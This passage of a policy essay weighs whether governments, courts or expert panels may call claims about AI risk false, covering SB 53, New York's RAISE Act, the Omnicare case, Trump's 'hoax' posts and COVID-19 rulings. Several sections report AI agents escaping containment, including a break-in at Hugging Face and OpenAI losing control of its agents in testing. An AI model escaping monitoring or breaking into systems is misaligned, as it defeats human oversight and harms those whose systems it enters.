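SB 53 doesn't penalize critics, journalists or politicians for being wrong. Unlike California's short-lived law on what doctors could tell patients about COVID-19, it also doesn't measure statements against expert consensus. It applies to exaggeration as well as reassurance, so a developer that invented dangers to make its model look powerful would violate it. But it covers only the developer's own statements about its models. If a company paid a trade association to say that AI is harmless, the ban probably wouldn't apply to the association.

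### New York's matching clause

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same ban and the same exception. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, the act's thresholds for computing power and revenue also match California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

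The New York act's penalties are somewhat higher, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed $10 million and $30 million. Again, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from large developers. The act creates no right for private citizens to sue.

California requires a framework that "describes how" a developer approaches risk, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles it. This difference in wording may matter more than the fines, because a detailed promise is easier to break and a court can more easily find that it was broken.

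### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The law is weak here because it lets a company write its own promise and benefit if the wording is unclear.

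Outsiders also have difficulty finding violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They describe the law as a way to generate evidence by having companies disclose their practices and public bodies check them, but they too want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

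The break-in at Hugging Face gave California Attorney General Rob Bonta something to check, and he opened a formal investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for documents at the end of September. Bonta sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public with assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It has also told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

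Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge about the assurances, because a problem that all the labs share can still make one lab's description of its safeguards false.

A court can judge statements like these well because it can compare what OpenAI said about monitoring with the monitoring records. It doesn't need to know whether AI will one day cause human extinction.

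However, the complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is much older and broader, letting the state sue over any deceptive business practice. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. SB 53's ban on false statements does not seem to have led to a penalty yet. Prosecutors may prefer laws that courts have interpreted for decades. If so, the ban adds less than its supporters hoped.

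### When an opinion can be misleading

A statement about monitoring is a statement of fact, while "We believe the risk is low" is an opinion. The leading US case on misleading opinions is Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015.

Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. Before selling shares, it filed a registration statement telling investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued.

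Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still break the law in three ways:

1. The speaker doesn't actually hold it.
2. It contains a false fact. For example, a company might say it believes its televisions have the best picture because it uses a patented technology, when it uses no such thing.
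3. It leaves out facts about how the speaker formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

The third way is the most useful for AI. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will assume it made some serious inquiry. The statement could mislead them if the company had never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. But investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. In Kagan's example, a company whose six senior lawyers approved would not necessarily have to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts.

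Omnicare interprets federal securities law, so a California court applying SB 53 would not have to follow it. But a court would probably find its reasoning about what listeners assume persuasive, because that reasoning has little to do with shares. Omnicare also applies directly to AI companies that sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement in November 2026, and investors who buy shares under a misleading registration statement can sue for their losses. A suit against a company of that size could cost it far more than $1 million.

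If a company announces, "We believe the catastrophic risk from our new model is low", and some of its staff disagree, the legal result under Omnicare's reasoning depends on who disagreed and about what.

| What the company knew | Likely result |
|---|---|
| One of the seven people who reviewed the model thought the risk was high | Not misleading, because readers don't expect unanimity |
| Most of the reviewers thought the risk was high, and executives overruled them without saying so | Probably misleading |
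| Nobody had tested the model for dangerous abilities | Probably misleading, because readers would assume that somebody had |
| The executives privately thought the risk was high | False, because they did not hold the opinion |
| Staff feared later AI systems but thought this model was safe | Not misleading, because the two views concern different systems |

The last row covers a case like Evan Hubinger's. A forecast about where AI is heading doesn't contradict an employer's statement that its current model is low-risk. The executives in the second row might have had good reasons for their statement, such as new test results. They could also have avoided the problem by adding that most of their reviewers disagreed, which would have been useful for the public to know.

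The court does not have to decide how high the risk is in any of these cases. It examines emails, test results and meeting minutes, as courts routinely do. Expert disagreement prevents a scientific panel from calling a forecast false, and it also protects honest speakers in court. Because expert estimates vary so widely, a prosecutor would struggle to show that a sincere and explained estimate of 5% or 25% was unreasonable.

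The drawback is that sincere errors go unpunished. If everyone at a company shares the same unfounded confidence, and the company has done the usual tests, its statement is probably lawful however wrong it is.

The word "low" is also ambiguous. An executive and a researcher might agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% but disagree about whether that is low, which is a dispute about values. A company could avoid this problem by stating a number or defining its terms, as the UN climate panel does. SB 53 partly addresses it by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. A court can then compare what a company said about a model with that company's thresholds.

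### Australia's attempt at a general law

The Australian government's Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Bill, introduced in September 2024, was much broader and covered content that anyone posted on digital platforms. Content would count as misinformation if it was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. The bill listed the kinds of harm that counted, including harm to elections, public health and the economy. It exempted satire, professional news, and reasonable communication for academic, artistic, scientific or religious purposes.

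The "reasonably verifiable" test is sensible and should have protected both Hubinger's forecast and Jensen Huang's. The claim that most AI researchers expect extinction would have counted as verifiable, but it probably isn't harmful enough for the bill to have covered it. On paper, the bill would have applied to very little of the argument about AI risk.

The difficulty was that the platforms would have applied the test. The media regulator would have overseen their systems for dealing with misinformation rather than ruling on individual posts, with fines of up to 5% of a platform's global turnover. A platform facing such a fine has a reason to remove doubtful posts along with false ones, and it has no special knowledge of AI risk. Under SB 53, by contrast, the company making the statement has the evidence, and a prosecutor has to prove a particular violation in court.

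In November 2024 Michelle Rowland, the communications minister, withdrew the bill because it could not pass the Senate, where the conservative opposition, the Greens and several independents opposed it. The withdrawal shows how hard it is to win support for a general misinformation law, but it is weak evidence about whether the test would have worked, since nobody ever applied it.

### Whether companies will stop talking about risk

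Even a law that covers only particular statements could discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk. A company that says nothing about the subject can't make a false statement about it, so its lawyers may tell executives and researchers to avoid it in interviews and blog posts. Those who disagree with the prevailing views would be the most likely to keep quiet, because their statements look most like errors. The public would then hear less from the people who know most about the models.

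This worry became more concrete in November 2026, when four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes many warnings from the defendants. They include the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The groups agree with the warnings ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and use them as evidence that the companies knew of the danger.

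Companies have a reason to keep quiet about danger whether or not the law punishes lies about it. A lawyer who read that complaint might advise a client to say less, but the suit doesn't depend on a ban on false statements, and the warnings would be just as useful to the plaintiffs if SB 53 had never passed.

The best reply to the objection is that SB 53 also requires companies to speak. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, it normally has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. Any frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A company that said nothing would violate these duties, but without the ban on false statements, a company could meet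 them with false reassurances.

This reply is strong for official documents but weak for everything else. The law sets no quality standard for assessments, companies can redact trade secrets, and the summaries about internal use stay confidential. A company could publish a dull, careful document and forbid its researchers to give interviews, so the objection is right that disclosure duties don't replace candid conversation.

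Whistleblower protection fills part of the gap. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general that the developer has broken the act, for example by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The law also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In the example above, the overruled reviewers could report that the company had hidden their conclusion.

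But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the committee's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors, including outside testers and auditors. This limit matters less for false statements, because California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report a violation of any statute, and SB 53 made such statements violations. An engineer outside the covered roles who reports a lie should therefore have some protection, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law may have none, and contractors remain unprotected.

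So far, companies have continued to speak publicly about AI risk. In the months after the ban took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by their models, and Hubinger published a frightening forecast while working at Anthropic. In its amended registration statement, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. These statements are weak evidence that the law has no chilling effect, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack on its systems, companies that sell shares have to warn investors about risks, and nobody can observe the interviews that researchers declined to give.

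Legislators could keep the ban but reduce the incentive to stay silent. Since 1995, US securities law has protected many forecasts by public companies from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings about what could make them wrong. A similar rule for AI could protect any estimate of catastrophic risk that the speaker explains and presents as a personal judgement. Hubinger could then publish a figure without asking a lawyer whether 10% was reasonable, but a company that lied about its test results would still be liable.

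## The view that elected governments may call a risk claim false

Governments can't wait for a lawsuit or a scientific panel to settle how dangerous AI is. They have to decide whether to permit new data centres, whether to restrict model training and which treaties to sign, and each decision depends on an assumption about the size of the risk. The last of the four views is that an elected government may state that assumption openly, even if that means calling a warning false.

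### The case for letting governments say so

The best argument for this view is that research can't settle where the burden of proof should lie, that is, whether officials should presume a new model safe or dangerous. Whoever chooses the presumption also chooses who will suffer if it is wrong. In a democracy, that choice should belong to people whom voters can remove. Voters can't remove the members of the UN's scientific panel or choose who runs an AI company.

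Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He presumably hoped that a government would slow them down. But anyone who wants elected governments to decide has to accept that a government may decide the warnings are wrong.

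Officials also need to be able to explain their policies. A president who declines to regulate AI because the danger seems remote is relying on a risk claim, and voters can't judge the policy if the president can't state that reason. Company leaders who warn of catastrophe have interests of their own, so it would be odd to let them speak more freely about the risk than an elected official can.

All of this supports a government's right to decide and to give reasons, but it doesn't make the government better informed. Officials may know from classified tests what a model can do now, but those tests would be little help in forecasting whether AI will kill everyone within ten years. A government that wants to leave AI alone can say that it considers the risk too small or too speculative to justify new rules. Voters elected it to make that judgement. But to call the forecast false, it would need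 evidence that nobody has.

### From a resignation to the "hoax" posts

Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. As Stanciuc explains, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger made the forecast of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon, agreeing with the warning and adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

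Politicians responded within a day. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development should slow and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

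President Trump answered them on Monday 14 September in a series of posts quoted by ABC News. He called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

He had allies in the industry. That same day he telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over a speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". The two agreed there was too much alarmism. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop"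 tied to the election season.

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so by using the word, the president claimed both that AI will not destroy humanity and that the people who warn of it don't believe what they are saying. The first claim is a forecast that nobody can check yet, but there is some evidence on the second. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", though someone trying to deceive people could write the same thing. Coxon's conduct is better evidence, because he gave up the job and said he was leaving the industry. Both could be badly mistaken about the risk without having tried to deceive anyone.

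One of Trump's own arguments also counts against the charge. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders are arguing against their own interests, which is normally a reason to take them more seriously.

The president's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg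 reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The president's opposition to strict rules had hardly changed, but his description of the risk had. In September he described people who asked for guardrails as part of a conspiracy, and by November he said he didn't mind guardrails. In these reported remarks, he neither took back the word "hoax" nor said what had changed his mind. Unlike a scientific panel, which has to publish and explain a revised finding, a politician can start describing a risk differently without issuing a correction to the people he accused.

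### Claims that foreign powers drive the opposition

The idea that opposition to AI comes from abroad was circulating in Congress before Coxon resigned. In June 2026 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI director and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centres. Days later Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). Cotton alleged that a network of left-wing American non-profits linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman based in Shanghai, had spent years producing content against AI infrastructure, with the Chinese government as its "ultimate paymaster". He also complained that prosecutors had charged nobody in the network under the foreign-agent law.

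*China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that on 23 September two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, made a similar allegation about tax-exempt groups and social media.

These allegations concern data centres. Opposing a local data centre is different from worrying about human extinction, and many people who worry about extinction have never objected to a data centre. The president combined the two positions in one post, describing people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for the neighbourhood as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

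A government with subpoena power and access to bank records is well placed to find out who paid for a campaign, and officials could reasonably publish what they found. But foreign funding, like a company's profit motive, would not show that a claim was false.

On 16 September, two days after the "hoax" posts, the Justice Department published a notice about unregistered foreign agents. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes part of the notice and explains the two laws involved. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or individual to register and disclose the relationship. Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general, and prosecutors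 have mostly used it in cases that resemble espionage. The quoted passage refers to covert funding and false affiliations but doesn't mention AI.

In *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein connected the notice to the president's posts and wrote that the administration had "declared war" on opponents of AI. He conceded that the notice did not identify any specific protests, so the link to AI critics is an inference from timing. In *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement instead interpreted the same notice as an attack on protests against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba.

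Other explanations for the notice have nothing to do with either group. FARA.us describes a presidential memorandum of September 2025 that had already prioritised foreign-agent enforcement for some non-governmental organisations. Even so, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026) discusses the notice as an unusual step.

Klippenstein summarised the notice as requiring anyone who publicly furthers the goals of a foreign power to notify the government. The laws are narrower and apply only to people who act as agents of a foreign principal. An American who wants AI slowed for their own reasons is not an agent, even if officials in Beijing want the same thing. But most demonstrators haven't read the statutes, so a warning about criminal liability for those who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", as Klippenstein quotes it, could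 keep cautious people at home even if no one is prosecuted.

### A hoax in Washington and a policy in London

Other governments took the warnings seriously. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted the September posts with calls for guardrails from Europe and China, and the contrast grew sharper in November.

That month Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China's economic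 planning agency had said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain has no AI law yet, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first.

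If a researcher had said in the autumn of 2026 that AI might escape human control, the American president would have called the claim a hoax and the British prime minister would have agreed with it. All three governments could read the same UN brief, which found no reliable estimate of the risk. The American government does not seem to have had facts that the British government lacked. More likely, they differed over what to presume and what they stood to lose from a slowdown.

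The Qiushi essay also counts against the theory that China is behind the alarm. If Beijing were spreading fears it didn't share, it would have little reason to print them in the journal it uses to instruct its own officials. A suspicious reader could answer that the party expected foreigners to read the essay too. In any case, the argument from voters' choice can't support an official Chinese verdict, because Chinese voters don't choose their national government.

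The British and Chinese warnings rest on no better evidence about the future than Trump's denial. Burnham's tipping point is a forecast, and even Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. The warnings differ from the denial in their wording, since saying that a tipping point "could" be near leaves room for disagreement. If Burnham had called Huang's estimate of 0% a hoax, that would have been the same mistake as Trump's.

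Official verdicts can also change within one country. The American government's position on climate change, which Trump called a hoax in the same series of posts, has changed more than once when a new president took office.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American law allows officials to call a claim false, but not to use the government's power to make somebody else suppress it. The Supreme Court explained the difference in National Rifle Association v. Vullo in May 2024.

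Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she publicly urged those companies to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that Vullo also met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The case was at an early stage, so the Supreme Court had to assume the allegations were true. All nine justices agreed that, if they were, Vullo had violated the First Amendment.

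Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion left officials free to criticise the NRA as forcefully as they liked and to try to persuade others to shun it, but not to threaten a third party in order to punish or suppress a view. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. The NRA got little practical benefit from its victory, because an appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Vullo had immunity since the law had not been clear enough at the time.

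By these tests, calling AI risk a hoax is persuasion. Some of Trump's other posts come closer to coercion. One told "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, and a few days later he wrote that the government would be "looking for BAD" through the criminal and civil justice system. He plainly has power over AI companies. ABC News reports that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. But the posts don't demand that anyone stop speaking. If an official privately told Anthropic that its troubles would ease once its researchers stopped talking about extinction, that would closely resemble the alleged offer to Lloyd's.

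Proving such government pressure would be hard, as Murthy v. Missouri showed a month after Vullo. Two states and several social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts, including some about COVID-19. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that the government caused the removals. Lawfare notes that platforms had their own reasons to moderate content, and that the majority thought many of the trial court's factual findings were clearly wrong. The justices did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment. A researcher whose employer cancelled an interview about AI risk would face the same problem, since the company could have acted on its own lawyers' advice.

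The Trump administration settled the Murthy case in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from threatening social media companies with punishment to get lawful posts removed. The parties agreed that calling speech "misinformation" doesn't remove its constitutional protection, and that officials may still say a post is wrong if they don't attach a threat. Judge Terry Doughty signed the decree, according to *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, an entry in MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia.

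The former Missouri attorney general who had filed the suit announced that "Missouri won big", while Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* pointed out that the plaintiffs had lost in the Supreme Court. The settlement's text supports the sceptics. Its ban lasts ten years but protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on five named platforms, so it wouldn't protect an AI researcher who had no part in the suit. If an agency breaks the ban, the court can do little more than order it to retract the threat. Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026) reported in April on a separate settlement that covers more people. In it, the State Department agreed not to use technology to knowingly suppress the protected speech of Americans or domestic media outlets.

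### Where the four views part

The law does not settle whether it is wise for officials to call a risk claim false. People who hold the four views disagree about this partly because they expect different results when officials try.

They disagree about whether official rulings on disputed science have usually been right, and whether officials corrected the ones that were wrong. A good record would support giving scientific authorities or governments more say, while a poor one would favour leaving the argument open or letting officials rule only on particular statements that a court can check against documents. They also disagree about whether labels work. If a label changes nobody's mind, it isn't worth the risk of putting it on a true claim. They disagree, too, about whether acting on a warning that turns out to be wrong does more harm than ignoring one that turns out to be right.

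## Whether official rulings on COVID-19 were right

COVID-19 provides the best recent record for checking official rulings on misinformation. Within about a year of the first cases, health agencies and platforms had declared many disputed claims about the virus true or false, and researchers have since gathered enough evidence to judge most of those rulings. Several were wrong or premature, but the evidence has mostly supported the ones about vaccines.

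### Airborne spread and masks

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, labelling the claim "FACT" in capitals. Its experts believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets from coughs and sneezes, which are too heavy to stay in the air for long. That was the usual view of respiratory viruses. Doctors had known about this virus for only three months, and there was little direct evidence either way.

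Researchers who study aerosols, particles small enough to float across a room, soon objected. In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to take airborne spread seriously, and WHO conceded that it could not rule it out in crowded indoor spaces. But Nogrady (2024) reports that WHO did not amend its official document on transmission until December 2021, 21 months after the original post. Medical Brief's *Why did it take 2 years for WHO to admit that COVID* quotes the new wording, in which WHO accepts that people can catch the virus by inhaling particles that pass through the air at short range. Sandman (2022), in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge*, reprints an email from August 2021 that already treats airborne spread as established and offers possible reasons for WHO's delay.

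The delay affected what people did. Nogrady describes how early advice focused on cleaning surfaces, washing hands and keeping a distance more than on masks and ventilation. Some researchers say that earlier recognition could have saved lives, and critics in Al Jazeera's *Two years of COVID* call WHO's early position a fatal error. That is plausible, though it would be hard to work out how many deaths better advice would have prevented.

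Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, said in November 2022 that WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier on the evidence then available. Her statement undercuts the defence that WHO went by the evidence at the time. If she is right, the dissenters met the "at the time" standard that researchers use to define misinformation before WHO did. A platform that used WHO's position to decide what was true would have wrongly labelled the dissenters' claims as misinformation.

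Early advice on masks was also wrong, but officials corrected it faster. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public. In the same message, he warned that health workers might run short. The two statements were compatible, since nurses know how to fit a mask and spend all day near sick people, but many readers wondered why masks would work only in hospitals.

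The science was unsettled. AllSides' *When the Science Is Messy*, which describes how a fact-checking project handles scientific disputes, notes that opinion on masks was divided, particularly before it became clear that people without symptoms could spread the virus. If only visibly sick people spread it, everyone else has much less reason to cover their faces. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, cited symptomless spread when it recommended cloth face coverings for the public. WHO broadened its advice in June.

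Adams had turned a lack of good evidence that masks worked into a claim that they didn't. The policy itself was defensible, and officials could have said that masks might help but that nurses needed them more. Most people would have understood that value judgement. Because officials based the policy on a factual claim instead, the later reversal looked like an admission that they had misled people.

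### Claims that the virus was man-made

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a notice that Facebook kept extending, says the company added the claim to its list after consulting WHO and other leading health organisations. Facebook described the claim as already debunked.

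Facebook's announcement was oddly timed, because it cited advice from WHO on a question that WHO had sent people to investigate and had not yet reported on. According to WHO (2025), a joint team of international and Chinese experts travelled to China in January and February 2021 to study the virus's origins, and published its report in March. The team had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the suspicion, only five days before the announcement.

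Facebook reversed the policy on 26 May, after 15 weeks, "in light of ongoing investigations" and after consulting public health experts again. Fortune (2021) notes that the change came as President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origins. Facebook cited no new finding that the virus was man-made, but a president had now publicly treated the question as open. Facebook made the decision itself, and the Supreme Court never decided in Murthy v. Missouri whether officials had unlawfully pressured platforms over posts like these.

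Facebook's wording covered claims that the virus was manufactured, which is narrower than people often remember. A laboratory can leak a natural virus that its staff collected from bats, so someone who suspects a leak isn't claiming that anyone made the virus. Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2* explains that WHO's expert group later treated the two ideas as separate hypotheses and found deliberate manipulation "largely unsupported". The claim that Facebook removed may well be false, but a moderator dealing with thousands of posts could easily have confused "made in a lab" with "escaped from a lab". Such mistakes add up at Facebook's scale. In April 2020, it used about 7,500 fact-checking articles to label some 50 million pieces of content, more than 6,000 per article.

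The evidence now favours an animal origin but is not conclusive. After more than three years of work, WHO's group of 27 experts concluded in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence suggests the virus passed to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. China had not given the group hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or biosafety records from the city's laboratories. The group's chair said that a laboratory leak "could not be investigated or excluded", Terra Daily reports. One member had resigned that week, and three others had asked the group to remove their names.

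Virologists who study the question are more confident. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two studies from 2022 which found that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market, and one from 2024 which found that the virus and animals susceptible to it had been in the same part of that market. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the research, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a cluster would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak. Sceptics reply that nobody has found an infected animal from the market and that the studies relied on incomplete Chinese data. The second objection is serious because, if officials searched for early cases mainly near the market, the cluster would partly reflect where they had searched.

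In January 2025, however, the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, with low confidence and no new intelligence, and said that both explanations remained plausible, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. The Energy Department had reached a similar view, also with low confidence.

Official statements have since moved to the opposite extreme. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced some government pages about COVID-19 with one titled "LAB LEAK: The True Origins of COVID-19". In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies, released declassified records under a headline that states a laboratory origin as fact, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. One declassified assessment from 2020 was much more cautious. According to U.S. Right to Know's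 *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, it found that the Wuhan laboratory had the capabilities a lab accident would require, but did not conclude that one had happened.

In about five years, the claim of a laboratory origin went from nearly forbidden on Facebook to an official position of the US government, although nobody had found decisive evidence in either direction. Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease specialist, seems to have described the evidence better in private, and health authorities would have had nothing to retract if they had published that description in 2020. NPR's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026) quotes notes that Republican lawmakers attribute to Fauci. One entry records that "there was not total agreement" among scientists on a call in February 2020. In later entries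 the writer is almost certain of a natural origin but keeps an open mind, adding that two possible explanations need not be equally probable.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

In October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and two other scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration against broad lockdowns. *The GBD is Silencing Me*, a critical article from Science-Based Medicine, summarises the plan as separating people vulnerable to severe COVID-19 from everyone else. Infections among the less vulnerable would then build up herd immunity, where so many people are immune that the virus cannot spread easily.

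Francis Collins directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. On 8 October he wrote to Fauci asking for "a quick and devastating published take down" of the Declaration's premises. AIER, the free-market institute that hosted the Declaration, obtained the email through a public records request. Collins also called the Declaration's authors "fringe" epidemiologists. RealClearWire's *The Plot to Silence a Fauci Critic* (2023) points out that The Washington Post quoted him using similar terms six days later.

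Anybody could read the Declaration, and neither Collins nor Fauci had it banned. Collins wanted someone to publish a rebuttal, which is normal for a scientist. But he ran the agency that funds much of American medical research, so a young epidemiologist who partly agreed with Bhattacharya had a good reason not to say so. Calling the authors fringe was also a comment on their standing and did not answer their argument. Vinay Prasad, a physician quoted by Science-Based Medicine, complained that officials with the powers of the federal government had "held zero debates".

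The Declaration relied on a fact, a forecast and a value judgment. It was well established that COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old than to the young. The forecast was that a country could protect its old people while the virus spread freely among everyone else. This was doubtful, since many old people live with younger relatives or depend on carers who go home at night. The value judgment was about how to weigh closed schools against extra deaths.

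No government carried out the plan as written, so nobody knows how it would have gone. The strongest evidence against it came in December 2020, when the United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccines. People infected that autumn to build up herd immunity would have caught the disease shortly before a vaccine could have protected them. The critics were probably right, but in October 2020 they were judging an untested policy.

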